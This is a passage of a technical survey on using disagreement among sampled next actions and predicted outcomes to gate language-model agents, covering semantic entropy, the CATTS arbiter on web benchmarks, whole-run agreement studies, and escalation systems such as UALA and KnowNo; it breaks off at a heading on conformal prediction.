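# Disagreement among sampled next actions and among sampled outcome predictions as gating signals for language-model agents

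## The agent loop, the two kinds of sample and the disagreement score

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by acting on an environment, such as a website, a file system or a company database. The model reads a description of the current situation and proposes a step, the software around it executes the step and returns the result, and the model reads the result and proposes another step. This cycle is the agent loop. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands among the steps that agents now take, so designers want to know whether a step is likely to be a mistake before it is executed.

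Some methods get this information by sampling the model repeatedly. A language model writes text by drawing each word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution, so the same model in the same situation can answer differently on different draws. If ten draws give the same answer, the model strongly favours that answer, and the more the draws differ, the less it favours any one of them. The amount of disagreement can then determine what happens next. In an agent, designers can repeatedly sample two different things, the next action and a prediction of what a given action will cause.

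### One turn of the loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the agent loop in terms that later work still uses. At each step, a policy chooses the next action based on the context, which consists of all the observations and actions so far and ends with the latest observation. *ReAct* added thoughts, which are passages of reasoning that the model writes into the context and that change nothing outside it.

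*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record in a company's digital workspace. Suppose the task is to correct the customer's address. The situation, s, consists of the task, the earlier steps and the record as the agent last read it. The model proposes a next action, a, which is to overwrite the address field. The software sends that command to the database, which returns an observation, o, such as the updated record, a success message or an error. The software adds the observation to the context, and the next turn begins.

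A designer can insert repeated sampling at two places in this turn. The policy comes before the choice of action:

a ~ π(a | s)

The line means that the action a is a draw from the policy π, given the situation s. Ten draws give ten proposals for one and the same situation. The world model comes after the choice but before the execution:

o ~ W(o | s, a)

The world model takes the situation and one particular action and predicts the observation that would come back. Ten draws give ten predictions for that same action, whereas samples from the policy are possible next actions.

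The sampled outcome predictions need to be for the same action. If a designer samples ten different actions and predicts the result of each one once, the predictions will differ because the actions differ, and their spread won't show whether the model can predict the effect of any of them.

A world model can be the same language model that the agent uses, given a different prompt, and Li and colleagues describe this version as typical. The prompt contains a description of the environment and the proposed action, and an instruction to predict the next observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instead presents a dedicated model, which predicts the next observation from the history and the current action in seven kinds of environment, including web pages and operating systems. Neither kind of prediction changes the real environment, so an agent can sample ten predictions of a deletion without deleting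 anything.

The letter s stands for what the model can see, which is usually a small part of the full state. In Li and colleagues' example, the full state of the workspace may include the contents of millions of files. A forecast can therefore go wrong because the outcome depends on something the agent cannot see, such as a lock that a colleague has placed on the record. The observation also shows only part of an action's consequences. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the environment but may return nothing informative. Ten forecasts of an empty reply would agree perfectly without predicting what the deletion will break.

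*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both proposed actions and predicted outcomes in one system. In a diagnostic on a household text game, the policy proposed four actions at each step, and a world model predicted the next observation for each distinct proposal. The predictions were exact for 99.7% of held-out observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed unseen objects. The world model gave only its most probable prediction for each action, so the experiment did not measure outcome disagreement, but it suggests that such disagreement would arise at actions like opening a closed cabinet. A second trained network scored the predicted results for the chance of eventual success. The agent completed 66.4% of games when it used these scores to choose among the four proposals,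 against 56.9% when it followed the majority vote, so the predictions evidently carried information that the votes did not.

### Grouping samples that mean the same thing

Samples of free text often differ in wording even when they agree in substance, so counting identical strings overstates disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) made this point about question answering in *Semantic Uncertainty* and proposed grouping answers by meaning, a remedy that agent builders later adopted. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. If each wording counts separately, the entropy (a measure of spread that is zero when all samples agree) is 0.94, the same as for a model that answers Paris, Rome and London in those proportions. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers the entropy to 0.33.

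Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other when read in the context of the question (mutual entailment). The question is needed because a one-word answer such as "Paris" implies nothing by itself. A small language model trained to recognise entailment judged which answers matched. When the researchers checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it was right in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Among ten answers to a trivia question, the main model gave an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when it answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not.

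Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on thirty combinations of model and question set. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The original formula needs the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which some providers do not disclose. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a discrete variant that estimates each group's probability as its share of the samples, and this variant did about as well. This kind of counting is easy to apply to agents. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, have a language model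 merge equivalent next actions, such as the answers "N/A" and "Not found", before counting votes.

Grouping can be too fine or too coarse. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about when a television service launched, which the model answered sometimes with the year and sometimes with the full date. The method put these answers in separate groups and scored the model as uncertain, although the difference probably did not matter. Grouping that is too coarse hides real disagreement.

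Equivalence is harder to judge for actions than for sentences. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that equivalence between sentences depends on meaning, while equivalence between actions also depends on their consequences for the task. Clicking a menu entry and typing a web address look nothing alike but may open the same page, and two delete commands that differ by one character in a path may destroy different folders. For outcome predictions, it is similarly unclear how much detail should count. Two success messages in different words belong together, but a prediction that a customer's address will change perhaps does not belong with one that also includes an automatic letter to the customer.

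### Entropy and margin

Once the samples are in groups, the score is simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of samples and n the number in a given group; the group's share is p = n / N. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the groups. The margin is the largest share minus the second largest:

Δ = p₁ − p₂

Take ten samples that fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the entropy are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so H = 0.90. The margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Other splits of ten samples give these values:

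| Split of ten samples | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0 |

Entropy usually rises as the margin falls, but the two measures can rank cases differently. An even split between two options can have lower entropy than a clear favourite with four rarely sampled alternatives, even though the even split is more doubtful by the margin. This happens because entropy also reflects how many options were sampled, while the margin measures only how far the favourite leads.

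The entropy value also depends on the logarithm base and the number of samples. With base-2 logarithms, the 6, 3, 1 split has an entropy of 1.30 bits. The maximum possible entropy grows with the number of samples, so a threshold that works for ten samples may not work for five. An option that the model would pick 5% of the time is missing from ten draws about 60% of the time, so an entropy of zero doesn't rule out some uncertainty.

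Both signals are calculated the same way. Suppose that, of ten sampled next actions, six overwrite the customer's address, three first open the account history and one asks the user to confirm. The action disagreement is 0.90. If the designer instead fixes the action "overwrite the address" and samples ten predictions of its outcome, of which six are success, three are a permission error and one is a conflict with someone else's edit, the outcome disagreement is also 0.90. This second score reflects uncertainty about how the database will respond, rather than about which action to take. Either score can be high while the other is zero.

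Oh and colleagues give this separation a mathematical form. Because entropies of successive events add up, the uncertainty of a whole turn is the entropy of the action plus the entropy of the observation given the action:

H(a, o | s) = H(a | s) + Σ π(a | s) H(o | s, a)

The second term averages over all the actions the policy might choose, so it can be low even when one action's outcome is very uncertain. Suppose the action with three votes out of ten has two equally likely outcomes, an entropy of 0.69, and the outcomes of the other actions are certain. The average is then only 0.21. An agent about to take that action needs the 0.69, which is why outcome disagreement refers to a single action. Oh and colleagues' equation also concerns the environment's actual responses, whose uncertainty, they note, is not easy to estimate. A world model's forecasts are a substitute, but their spread mixes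 real unpredictability in the environment with the model's ignorance of it.

### The gate

A gate turns the score into a decision using a threshold and a response. In the simplest form, the agent executes the most common action if the entropy is at or below a threshold τ and triggers the response if it is higher. If the score is the margin, the comparison is reversed, because a small margin means high disagreement. In 2022, Yao and colleagues used a rule of this type, in which the model searched Wikipedia whenever fewer than half of the samples gave its most common answer. The response to high disagreement may be to gather more information with a tool, ask the user, let an arbiter (an extra model call) choose among the sampled actions, replan, defer to a larger model or a person, or abstain.

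Lin and colleagues connect the threshold to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970. Let r be the chance that the action is wrong, C the loss from a wrong action and c the loss from handing the decision to someone who will get it right. The expected loss from acting is r × C, so the agent should act as long as r is less than c / C. If a mistake is twenty times as bad as a question to a supervisor, the agent should act only when the chance of error is below 5%.

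An agent's gate falls short of this rule in two ways. First, r is a probability and a disagreement score is not. An entropy of 0.90 corresponds to no fixed chance of error, so the designer has to find a workable τ by trial on tasks with known results. Second, the harm a mistake does changes from step to step. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong recipient, where the chance of error may be equal but only the file can be closed again. They would rather use the intervention advantage, which is the expected value of the result if someone intervenes now minus the expected value if the agent carries on. A single threshold on disagreement approximates this only where mistakes do about the same harm and intervention helps about equally.

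### A stand-in for the chance of error

Disagreement is therefore only a proxy for the chance of error. Samples may differ even when every sampled action would work, as when an agent needs two files and can read them in either order. Lin and colleagues call this benign diversity. Samples may also agree on a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples, and they exclude errors that a model has learned and repeats.

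Two other stand-ins need no repeated sampling. One is the probability the model assigned to its own words as it generated them. The other is stated confidence, a rating of its own certainty that the model includes in its output. Both take little compute, though the probabilities are not consistently available for many leading models. Oh and colleagues tested both with two models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and measured how well they separated failed tasks from successful ones. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 for scores built on word probabilities and between 0.52 and 0.69 for stated confidence, in many cases close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both scores were averaged over whole tasks, so these results don't show how well either would pick out a single bad step. Lin and colleagues tested agents' stated confidence at points within tasks and found that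 it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Oh and colleagues did not test sampling and consider it to require too much computation for long tasks. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy outperformed a method that needs no repeated sampling, scoring 0.790 against 0.687. That method was a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer was correct, rather than a measure of word probabilities or stated confidence. The comparison also covered single questions with sentence-length answers.

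## Disagreement among sampled next actions

Lee and colleagues built Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), a gate based on action disagreement for agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Test-time scaling means spending more computation on using a model instead of on training it. CATTS samples several next actions at every step and executes the most common one if the samples mostly agree. Otherwise, an arbiter chooses among them.

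### How CATTS turns samples into a decision

The agent in the main experiments ran on gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. At each step it read a simplified version of the web page's code and could use eight tools, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, searching and ending the task with an answer. One turn of CATTS has five stages:

1. The software gives the model the same situation N times and collects N proposed actions. N was 5 in the main comparison.
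2. It parses each proposal into a tool and its arguments, such as a click on element 15.
3. It groups equivalent actions, using an extra model call where two proposals differ only in the text they would enter.
4. It divides the size of each group by N. The resulting shares are the vote distribution, and the entropy and the margin follow from them.
5. It applies the gate. The score is either the entropy or one minus the margin, and the software calls the arbiter only if the score is above the threshold τ.

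The arbiter is the same model, gpt-oss-120b, with a different prompt. It receives the user's request, the earlier actions, the current page and one candidate from each group, and outputs the number of the candidate to execute.

Five samples can split in only seven ways, so the table lists the gate's decision for every split, using the margin score with τ = 0.5.

| Split of five samples | Entropy | 1 − margin | Decision at τ = 0.5 on the margin score |
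|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | execute |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | execute |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | call the arbiter |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 | call the arbiter |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.8 | call the arbiter |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1 | call the arbiter |
| five groups of 1 | 1.61 | 1 | call the arbiter |

The choice of score matters for intermediate splits. An entropy gate with τ = 0.8 executes the most common action after a 3-2 split and calls the arbiter after a 3-1-1 split. A margin gate with τ = 0.7 does the opposite.

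### Each sample contains its own reasoning

The prompt tells the model to write an analysis and then exactly one function call. The software rejects any response without reasoning and requests another. Each of the N samples therefore contains newly generated reasoning and the action it leads to, but the vote counts only the actions.

A designer could save some output by keeping one passage of reasoning and resampling only the function call, but this would measure something else. Let r be the reasoning. An action drawn with fresh reasoning comes from

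π(a | s) = Σ P(r | s) π(a | r, s)

where the sum runs over all the lines of reasoning the model might write. An action drawn after one fixed passage comes from π(a | r, s) alone. On average, the entropy of the second distribution can't exceed that of the first, and the difference between them is the extent to which the reasoning settles the action.

Suppose that six lines of reasoning out of ten end with "the product must be further down the page" and four end with "the product must be in another category". Ten complete samples would split six to four between scrolling and clicking, with an entropy of 0.67. If the designer keeps whichever passage came first and resamples only the function call, all ten samples will probably agree and the entropy will be zero. The gate would then allow an action that the model would have rejected in 40% of fresh attempts. Lee and colleagues did not compare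 the two ways of sampling, so the size of this effect is unknown. Resampling only the call would reduce token use only slightly, because most of the tokens (words and word fragments) in their experiments came from the input.

### Voting and arbitration at every step

The main experiments used two sets of web tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, and a program checks whether the agent reached the right page or made the right change to a database. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and another language model judges success. Its tasks average 17.4 steps, compared with 8 to 12 for WebArena-Lite. The token counts in the table cover everything the models read and wrote during one task.

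| Method | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority vote, N = 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Majority vote, N = 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| Majority vote, N = 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Arbiter at every step, N = 5 | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
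| CATTS, entropy, best τ, N = 5 | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS, margin, best τ, N = 5 | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

Voting at every step is a poor use of extra samples. On WebArena-Lite, taking five samples raised success by 3.6 points but used almost five times the tokens, and going from five samples to twenty added only 0.6 points. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell with every increase in the number of samples from one to twenty.

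Adding an arbiter at every step improved on voting by only 0.4 points on WebArena-Lite but by 7.2 points on Online-Mind2Web. Lee and colleagues then took a vote among the choices of several arbiters. Ten arbiters reached 44.6% on WebArena-Lite and 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and twenty did worse on both.

Across the 495 runs examined, those in which the arbiter never overruled strong agreement (a margin above 0.7) succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those in which it did so at least once. The rate was 36.6% with exactly one overruling and 29.6% with two or more. In one of the runs with an overruling, the agent was looking for meat substitutes in an online grocery. Nine of ten samples proposed scrolling down, which was correct because the category was lower on the page. The arbiter chose the tenth proposal, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the agent never recovered.

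These success rates don't prove that overruling caused the failures, because a run that is already going badly tends to last longer, which gives the arbiter more chances to overrule. The grocery case is better evidence, because a run in which the agent followed the majority did succeed.

Lee and colleagues also compared the arbiter with majority voting on tasks grouped by average entropy. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse than voting on tasks with average entropy between 0 and 0.3, and 4 to 6 points better on tasks with higher entropy. This comparison is more informative than the count of overrulings because both methods faced the same tasks. It supports using a gate that keeps the majority's choice when the samples agree and calls the arbiter when they don't.

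A gate can only help if agreement and disagreement are both common, and on WebArena-Lite they were. With ten samples per step, about 40% of steps had complete agreement, and about 49% had an entropy above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement was also higher in failed runs than in successful ones, and the gap widened at later steps. Part of that late disagreement may result from earlier mistakes, since an agent on the wrong page often has no obvious next action.

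### How much the gate adds

With the best threshold, CATTS reached 47.9% on WebArena-Lite using the margin and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web using the entropy. The Online-Mind2Web result is 11.8 points above majority voting with five samples. The arbiter alone accounts for 7.2 of those points, and choosing when to call it accounts for the other 4.6.

On WebArena-Lite the gate used 12% fewer tokens than majority voting, even though it draws the same five samples and adds arbiter calls on roughly half the steps. The saving most likely comes from shorter runs, since an agent that makes better choices needs fewer steps to finish. The gate still used about four times as many tokens there as taking a single sample per step, and more than five times as many on Online-Mind2Web.

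Lee and colleagues picked the thresholds by trying seven values, from 0.2 to 0.8, and reporting the one with the highest success rate. This overstates the method's success rate, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. On WebArena-Lite, the average success rate over all the thresholds was 45.6%, 2.4 percentage points above majority voting.

The sweep results also indicate how large the noise is. With five samples and the margin score, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 define the same gate, because no split has a score between 0.4 and 0.6. Both gates execute when at least four of the five samples agree and call the arbiter otherwise, yet their reported success rates are 45.5% and 47.9%. Similarly, a threshold of 0.2 calls the arbiter at every step without full agreement. When all five samples agree, the arbiter has only one candidate, so this gate should make the same choices as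 an arbiter called at every step. It scored 45.5%, compared with 42.8% for the constant arbiter.

Methods that are effectively identical can therefore differ by two or three points on WebArena-Lite. The figures for voting and constant arbitration are averages of three runs, but every figure in the threshold sweep equals a whole number of tasks out of 165, which is what a single run would give. The advantage on WebArena-Lite is probably real but smaller than the increase from 42.4% to 47.9% suggests. The advantage on Online-Mind2Web is larger, although all the results there come from single runs.

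Lee and colleagues tested separately how much a badly chosen threshold would lower success. They drew a random subset of tasks 200 times, each time picking the best threshold for that subset and applying it to the whole benchmark. They measured how far success fell below what the best threshold for the whole benchmark achieved. With a subset of 10% of the tasks and ten samples per step, the average loss was about one point for the entropy gate on both benchmarks and for the margin gate on WebArena-Lite, and 1.8 points for the margin gate on Online-Mind2Web. The subset rarely identified the best threshold, but the loss was small because many thresholds did about equally well. They suggest 0.5 as a default for designers who have no data.

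The subsets came from the same benchmark as the final test, so this check shows that a few tasks are enough to tune the gate for similar tasks. It doesn't show that the same threshold will work on other websites or with another model. The flat results could also mean that the exact rule for calling the arbiter matters little.

The gate also beat voting in three other settings, by 1.8 to 6.1 points. On WebArena-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded on 44.0% of tasks with the gate, 43.2% with constant arbitration and 42.2% with voting, averaged over three runs. For Qwen3.5-122B, the figures were 40.6%, 35.8% and 34.5%. On GoBrowse, a set of 341 easier tasks, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 90.4% with the gate and 88.0% with voting.

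### When votes split without a mistake

The main weakness of action disagreement is that sampled actions can disagree when nothing is wrong, either because the software counts near-identical actions as different or because several actions would work equally well.

Counting near-identical actions separately can change which action wins. Suppose an agent is shopping for vegan sausages and the designer samples ten actions. Three samples search for "vegan sausage", three search for "vegan sausages" and four scroll down. Scrolling wins with four votes, although six of the ten samples were searches. The entropy is 1.09 and the margin 0.1. Grouping the two searches makes searching win by 6 to 4 and lowers the entropy to 0.67. Lee and colleagues call this problem vote splitting, and drawing more samples can make it worse by adding more wordings of the same action.

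On GoBrowse, grouping helped but did not make additional votes reliably useful. Without grouping, success was 83.3% with either one or eight samples, 81.8% with sixteen and 80.1% with thirty-two. Grouping raised success to 84.5% with eight samples, but only to 82.1% with sixteen, still below the result for a single sample.

The remedy is also narrow. The model that groups actions compares them only if they use the same tool on the same page element, and only where the agent enters text, runs a search or gives its final answer. Its prompt tells it to keep two actions separate when unsure. These limits keep it from merging searches for "apple store" and "apple id login", but clicks on two different links to the same page still count as disagreement. Lee and colleagues suspect that vote splitting caused the decline on Online-Mind2Web. Their method groups actions before counting them, so any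 splitting there would have to be among equivalent actions that the grouping fails to merge.

No method that groups actions by wording can handle benign diversity, where the sampled actions differ but would all work. In CATTS, such a split triggers one unnecessary arbiter call. It would be more disruptive in a system that stopped to ask a person.

These harmless splits also accumulate over a long task. Lin and colleagues point out that the sum of the entropies of all the steps in a run does not estimate the chance that the run succeeds. The sum is high for a run with many interchangeable steps and low for a run with one confident mistake.

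### Disagreement between whole runs

A designer can run the whole task several times and compare the runs instead of resampling one step. Each run continues from its own choices, so the comparison can show what a small difference at one step leads to. If two runs fill in a form in different orders but end with the same result, comparing their results ignores the difference.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested an agent on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. The agent could search for article titles, read an article and give an answer. Four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences.

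Models were more accurate when their runs agreed more. When a model used at most two different sequences on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, and when it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. The best measure of disagreement for each model separated wrong majority answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On a subset of 100 questions, Mehta tested three models and found an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement and 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' own confidence ratings.

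Some of this association reflects question difficulty, since hard questions produce both more searching and more errors. Mehta estimated difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models and adjusted for it. The correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was then −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and for Llama, and about zero for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to its high accuracy, which left little variation to explain. For most of these models, disagreement adds only a little to what question difficulty already predicts. It may still be useful as a stand-in for difficulty when a designer has no other estimate.

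Mehta found that a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy from 73.6% to 87.2% for Llama, from 81.5% to 87.8% for Claude and from 79.6% to 88.1% for GPT-5, but the systems then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini gained just over one point, so agreement among its three runs was almost no evidence that the answer was right. The filter keeps mainly the easier questions, so its accuracy is not comparable with accuracy on the full set.

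Measured disagreement depends on what counts as a difference between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences of tool calls per ten runs, but many of these sequences used nearly the same tools with minor changes in order. Counting distinct sequences treats such runs as complete disagreement. Yagubyan (2026), summarised in *Skill Roulette* (2026), separated the choice of tools from their arguments. Across six models and 19 tasks with simulated tools, models that were consistent in their sequence of tools were more often correct, while consistency in the arguments had no significant link with correctness. This is a weak reason to ignore arguments, because 19 tasks may be too few to detect a link and because an argument can determine, for example, whose money moves in a refund.

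Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whole-run agreement on tasks where the agent changes things. They used 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a test of tool calling, and 278 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. For each of five models, they recorded one run with randomness turned off and three with it turned on, then measured how well the first run's agreement with the other three predicted whether it had succeeded. They compared the runs by which tools the agent used, how often it used each one, the order of its actions and its final messages. A separate language model also judged whether two runs reached the same outcome.

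No measure was reliable for every model and set of tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best measure of each type for each model and set of tasks after seeing the results, which favours types with many variants. Chosen this way, the comparisons of actions averaged an AUROC of 0.705. Asking the model to assess its own finished run averaged 0.691 and took one extra call instead of three extra runs. The probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its actions averaged 0.628. These probabilities take the reasoning before the action as given, so they miss uncertainty in that reasoning, as does resampling only the function call.

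Whole-run agreement did best on some of the airline tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, the judge's comparison of outcomes scored 0.868, while the best self-assessment scored 0.430. On the telecom tasks, the same kind of comparison scored 0.342 for GPT-4o mini, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 11% of those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other.

Two results are directly relevant to gates that work at a single step. Mehta measured how often the runs agreed on their actions up to the second step. This agreement predicted whether the final answer was correct barely better than chance (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60). Bouchard and Chauhan replayed GPT-4o mini's recorded airline runs and, at each of 647 decision points, resampled only the next action five times without executing it. Agreement on the action's name, averaged over the run, predicted success with an AUROC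 of 0.588 at best.

Bouchard and Chauhan lean toward the view that whole runs carry a better signal than single steps, but the experiment doesn't establish a difference. The best whole-run measure for the same model and tasks scored 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.461 to 0.810, and the experiment covered only 50 tasks, of which the model completed 12. The test also treated actions with the same name as identical, so cancelling the right booking and cancelling the wrong one counted as agreement. Neither study looked at whether disagreement at a step predicts an error at that step, which is what a gate relies on. CATTS offers indirect evidence that it does, since arbitration helped where the votes were split.

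Run length is a simpler explanation for part of these results. Mehta found that questions with longer runs had more distinct sequences, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74, as expected when every extra step is another chance to diverge. Bouchard and Chauhan tested how well the number of turns alone predicts success, treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed. On the airline tasks, this count beat the best agreement measure for three of the five models, and it needs no additional runs. Run length and agreement between whole runs are known only at the end, so they can help a designer decide whether to trust a finished result but cannot stop a bad action before the agent takes it.

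Repeating a run is also safe only when the runs can't affect each other or the world. Mehta's agent only read from a fixed collection of articles, and the bookings and orders in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests existed only in a simulation. An agent that issued a real refund in each of four runs would pay the customer four times, so a designer needs a separate copy of the environment for each run. Resampling the next action doesn't require this, because the software executes only one of the proposals.

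## Calling a tool, a larger model or a person when the agent is unsure what to do

When the votes split in CATTS, the same model that produced them arbitrates, with the same page as input. Another call to that model cannot supply a fact it lacks or clarify an ambiguous instruction from the user. A designer can instead send doubtful cases to a search tool, a person or a larger model, as in UALA, KnowNo and ReDAct. None of these three systems uses action disagreement as its gating signal, although ReDAct reports a measurement of how well it would have worked.

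### UALA: compare answers, then search, then ask

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, built a question-answering agent that searches only when it is unsure. The model first answers without any tool. The software scores the uncertainty of that answer and returns the answer if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the agent searches Wikipedia or Google for evidence, using the same loop of thoughts, actions and observations as *ReAct*. The software scores the new answer, and if that is also too uncertain, a person answers the question.

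One version of the score uses repeated sampling. The model produces a primary answer by choosing the most probable word at every point, then nine more answers at a temperature of 0.7 (the temperature sets how much randomness goes into each word). The uncertainty is the share of the nine that differ from the primary answer:

u = (number of samples that differ from the primary answer) / 9

If six samples match the primary answer and three don't, u is 0.33. Unlike entropy, u measures how much the samples disagree with the primary answer. If all nine samples agreed on a different answer, their entropy would be zero but u would be 1, which is more useful when the software has to decide whether to return the primary answer.

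These samples are answers to the whole question, not next actions or outcome predictions. The gate runs only before the first search and after the last one, so it doesn't check the searches in between. The method suits tasks that end in a short answer and change nothing along the way. An agent that edits customer records, for example, has no comparable answer to sample before it starts making changes.

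The other version of the score uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a single answer and needs no extra samples.

Han and colleagues set the threshold using the uncertainty scores of training questions that the model answered correctly without tools. For the version based on word probabilities, they chose the 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of those scores do not exceed. On similar questions, about one in ten correct answers will therefore trigger an unnecessary search. The calculation leaves out wrong answers, so it doesn't limit how many of them are accepted without a search.

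The version with nine samples used the average score of the correct answers as its threshold, which can be much stricter. Suppose 70 of 100 correct answers score 0 and the other 30 score 0.33. The average is 0.1, so a single dissenting sample (a score of 0.11) triggers a search, and 30% of the correct answers trigger one. This probably explains why the sampling version searched almost three times as often on HotpotQA.

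The table gives results for a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. The numbers in parentheses are total tool calls.

| Method | HotpotQA, 500 questions | StrategyQA, 229 questions | MMLU, 570 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, better of two prompts | 34.8% | 57.6% | 69.0% |
| Majority vote over nine answers | 39.4% | 58.5% | 70.0% |
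| Search on every question | 32.0% (2,114) | 55.5% (709) | 55.8% (1,824) |
| UALA, word probabilities | 38.2% (403) | 65.5% (134) | 69.8% (662) |
| UALA, nine samples | 39.8% (1,183) | 63.8% (234) | 67.9% (641) |
| UALA, nine samples, with fallback | 41.3% (1,183) | 66.9% (234) | 72.2% (641) |

Searching on every question did worse than not searching at all, partly because some searches ran out of steps before reaching an answer. The fallback in the last row returns the direct answer in those cases. Gating cut tool calls on HotpotQA by 44% with nine samples and by 81% with word probabilities, and accuracy rose in both cases.

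The sampling gate compares less favourably with majority voting, which also takes nine samples but never searches. Voting scored within half a point of the gate on HotpotQA and two points above it on MMLU. The gate beat voting on all three sets only with the fallback, and its 1.9-point lead on HotpotQA is about ten questions.

Llama 2 70B, the other main model, shows the risk of gating calls to a weak tool. It answered 64.7% of MMLU questions correctly without the tool, but only 56.7% with the sampling gate and no fallback. Searching on every question gave 30.7%, so the gate was sending uncertain questions to a tool that usually made the answers worse. Adding the fallback raised accuracy to 70.3%. High uncertainty shows that a question is hard for the model, but the designer still has to test whether the tool helps with hard questions.

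Han and colleagues simulated the person by inserting the correct answer, so their figures are an upper limit on what human help would add. With the word-probability score, this help raised ChatGPT's accuracy on HotpotQA only from 38.2% to 41.4%. The second check therefore caught 16 of the agent's roughly 309 remaining mistakes, or about 5%. On MMLU it caught about 20%. The software used the same threshold before and after the search, although the threshold came from answers given without a search. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such a threshold may not suit answers reached with tools.

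They also tried the model's stated confidence as the score. At any threshold from 0.1 to 0.7, the agent made fewer than 100 tool calls on HotpotQA. At 0.9 it made 1,109, and accuracy fell from about 37% to 34.4%. The ratings were evidently so tightly clustered that a designer could hardly set a threshold that gave a moderate number of searches.

### KnowNo: ask whenever more than one option survives

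UALA's threshold comes with no promise about how often the final answer will be wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, offered such a promise for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Their example is a robot that receives the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, chooses the next step as follows:

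1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. The software labels them A to D and adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software presents the five options as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter. After scaling to add up to 1, these are the scores.
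3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. The options it keeps form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Like action disagreement, the score concerns the next action, but it is read once from the model's probabilities instead of counted from samples. Ren and colleagues took the idea partly from Kuhn and colleagues' work on grouping answers by meaning. Asking the model for options that already differ in meaning removes the need to draw many samples and group them. However, the score then depends on how the model handles multiple-choice questions. For example, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were.

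#### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

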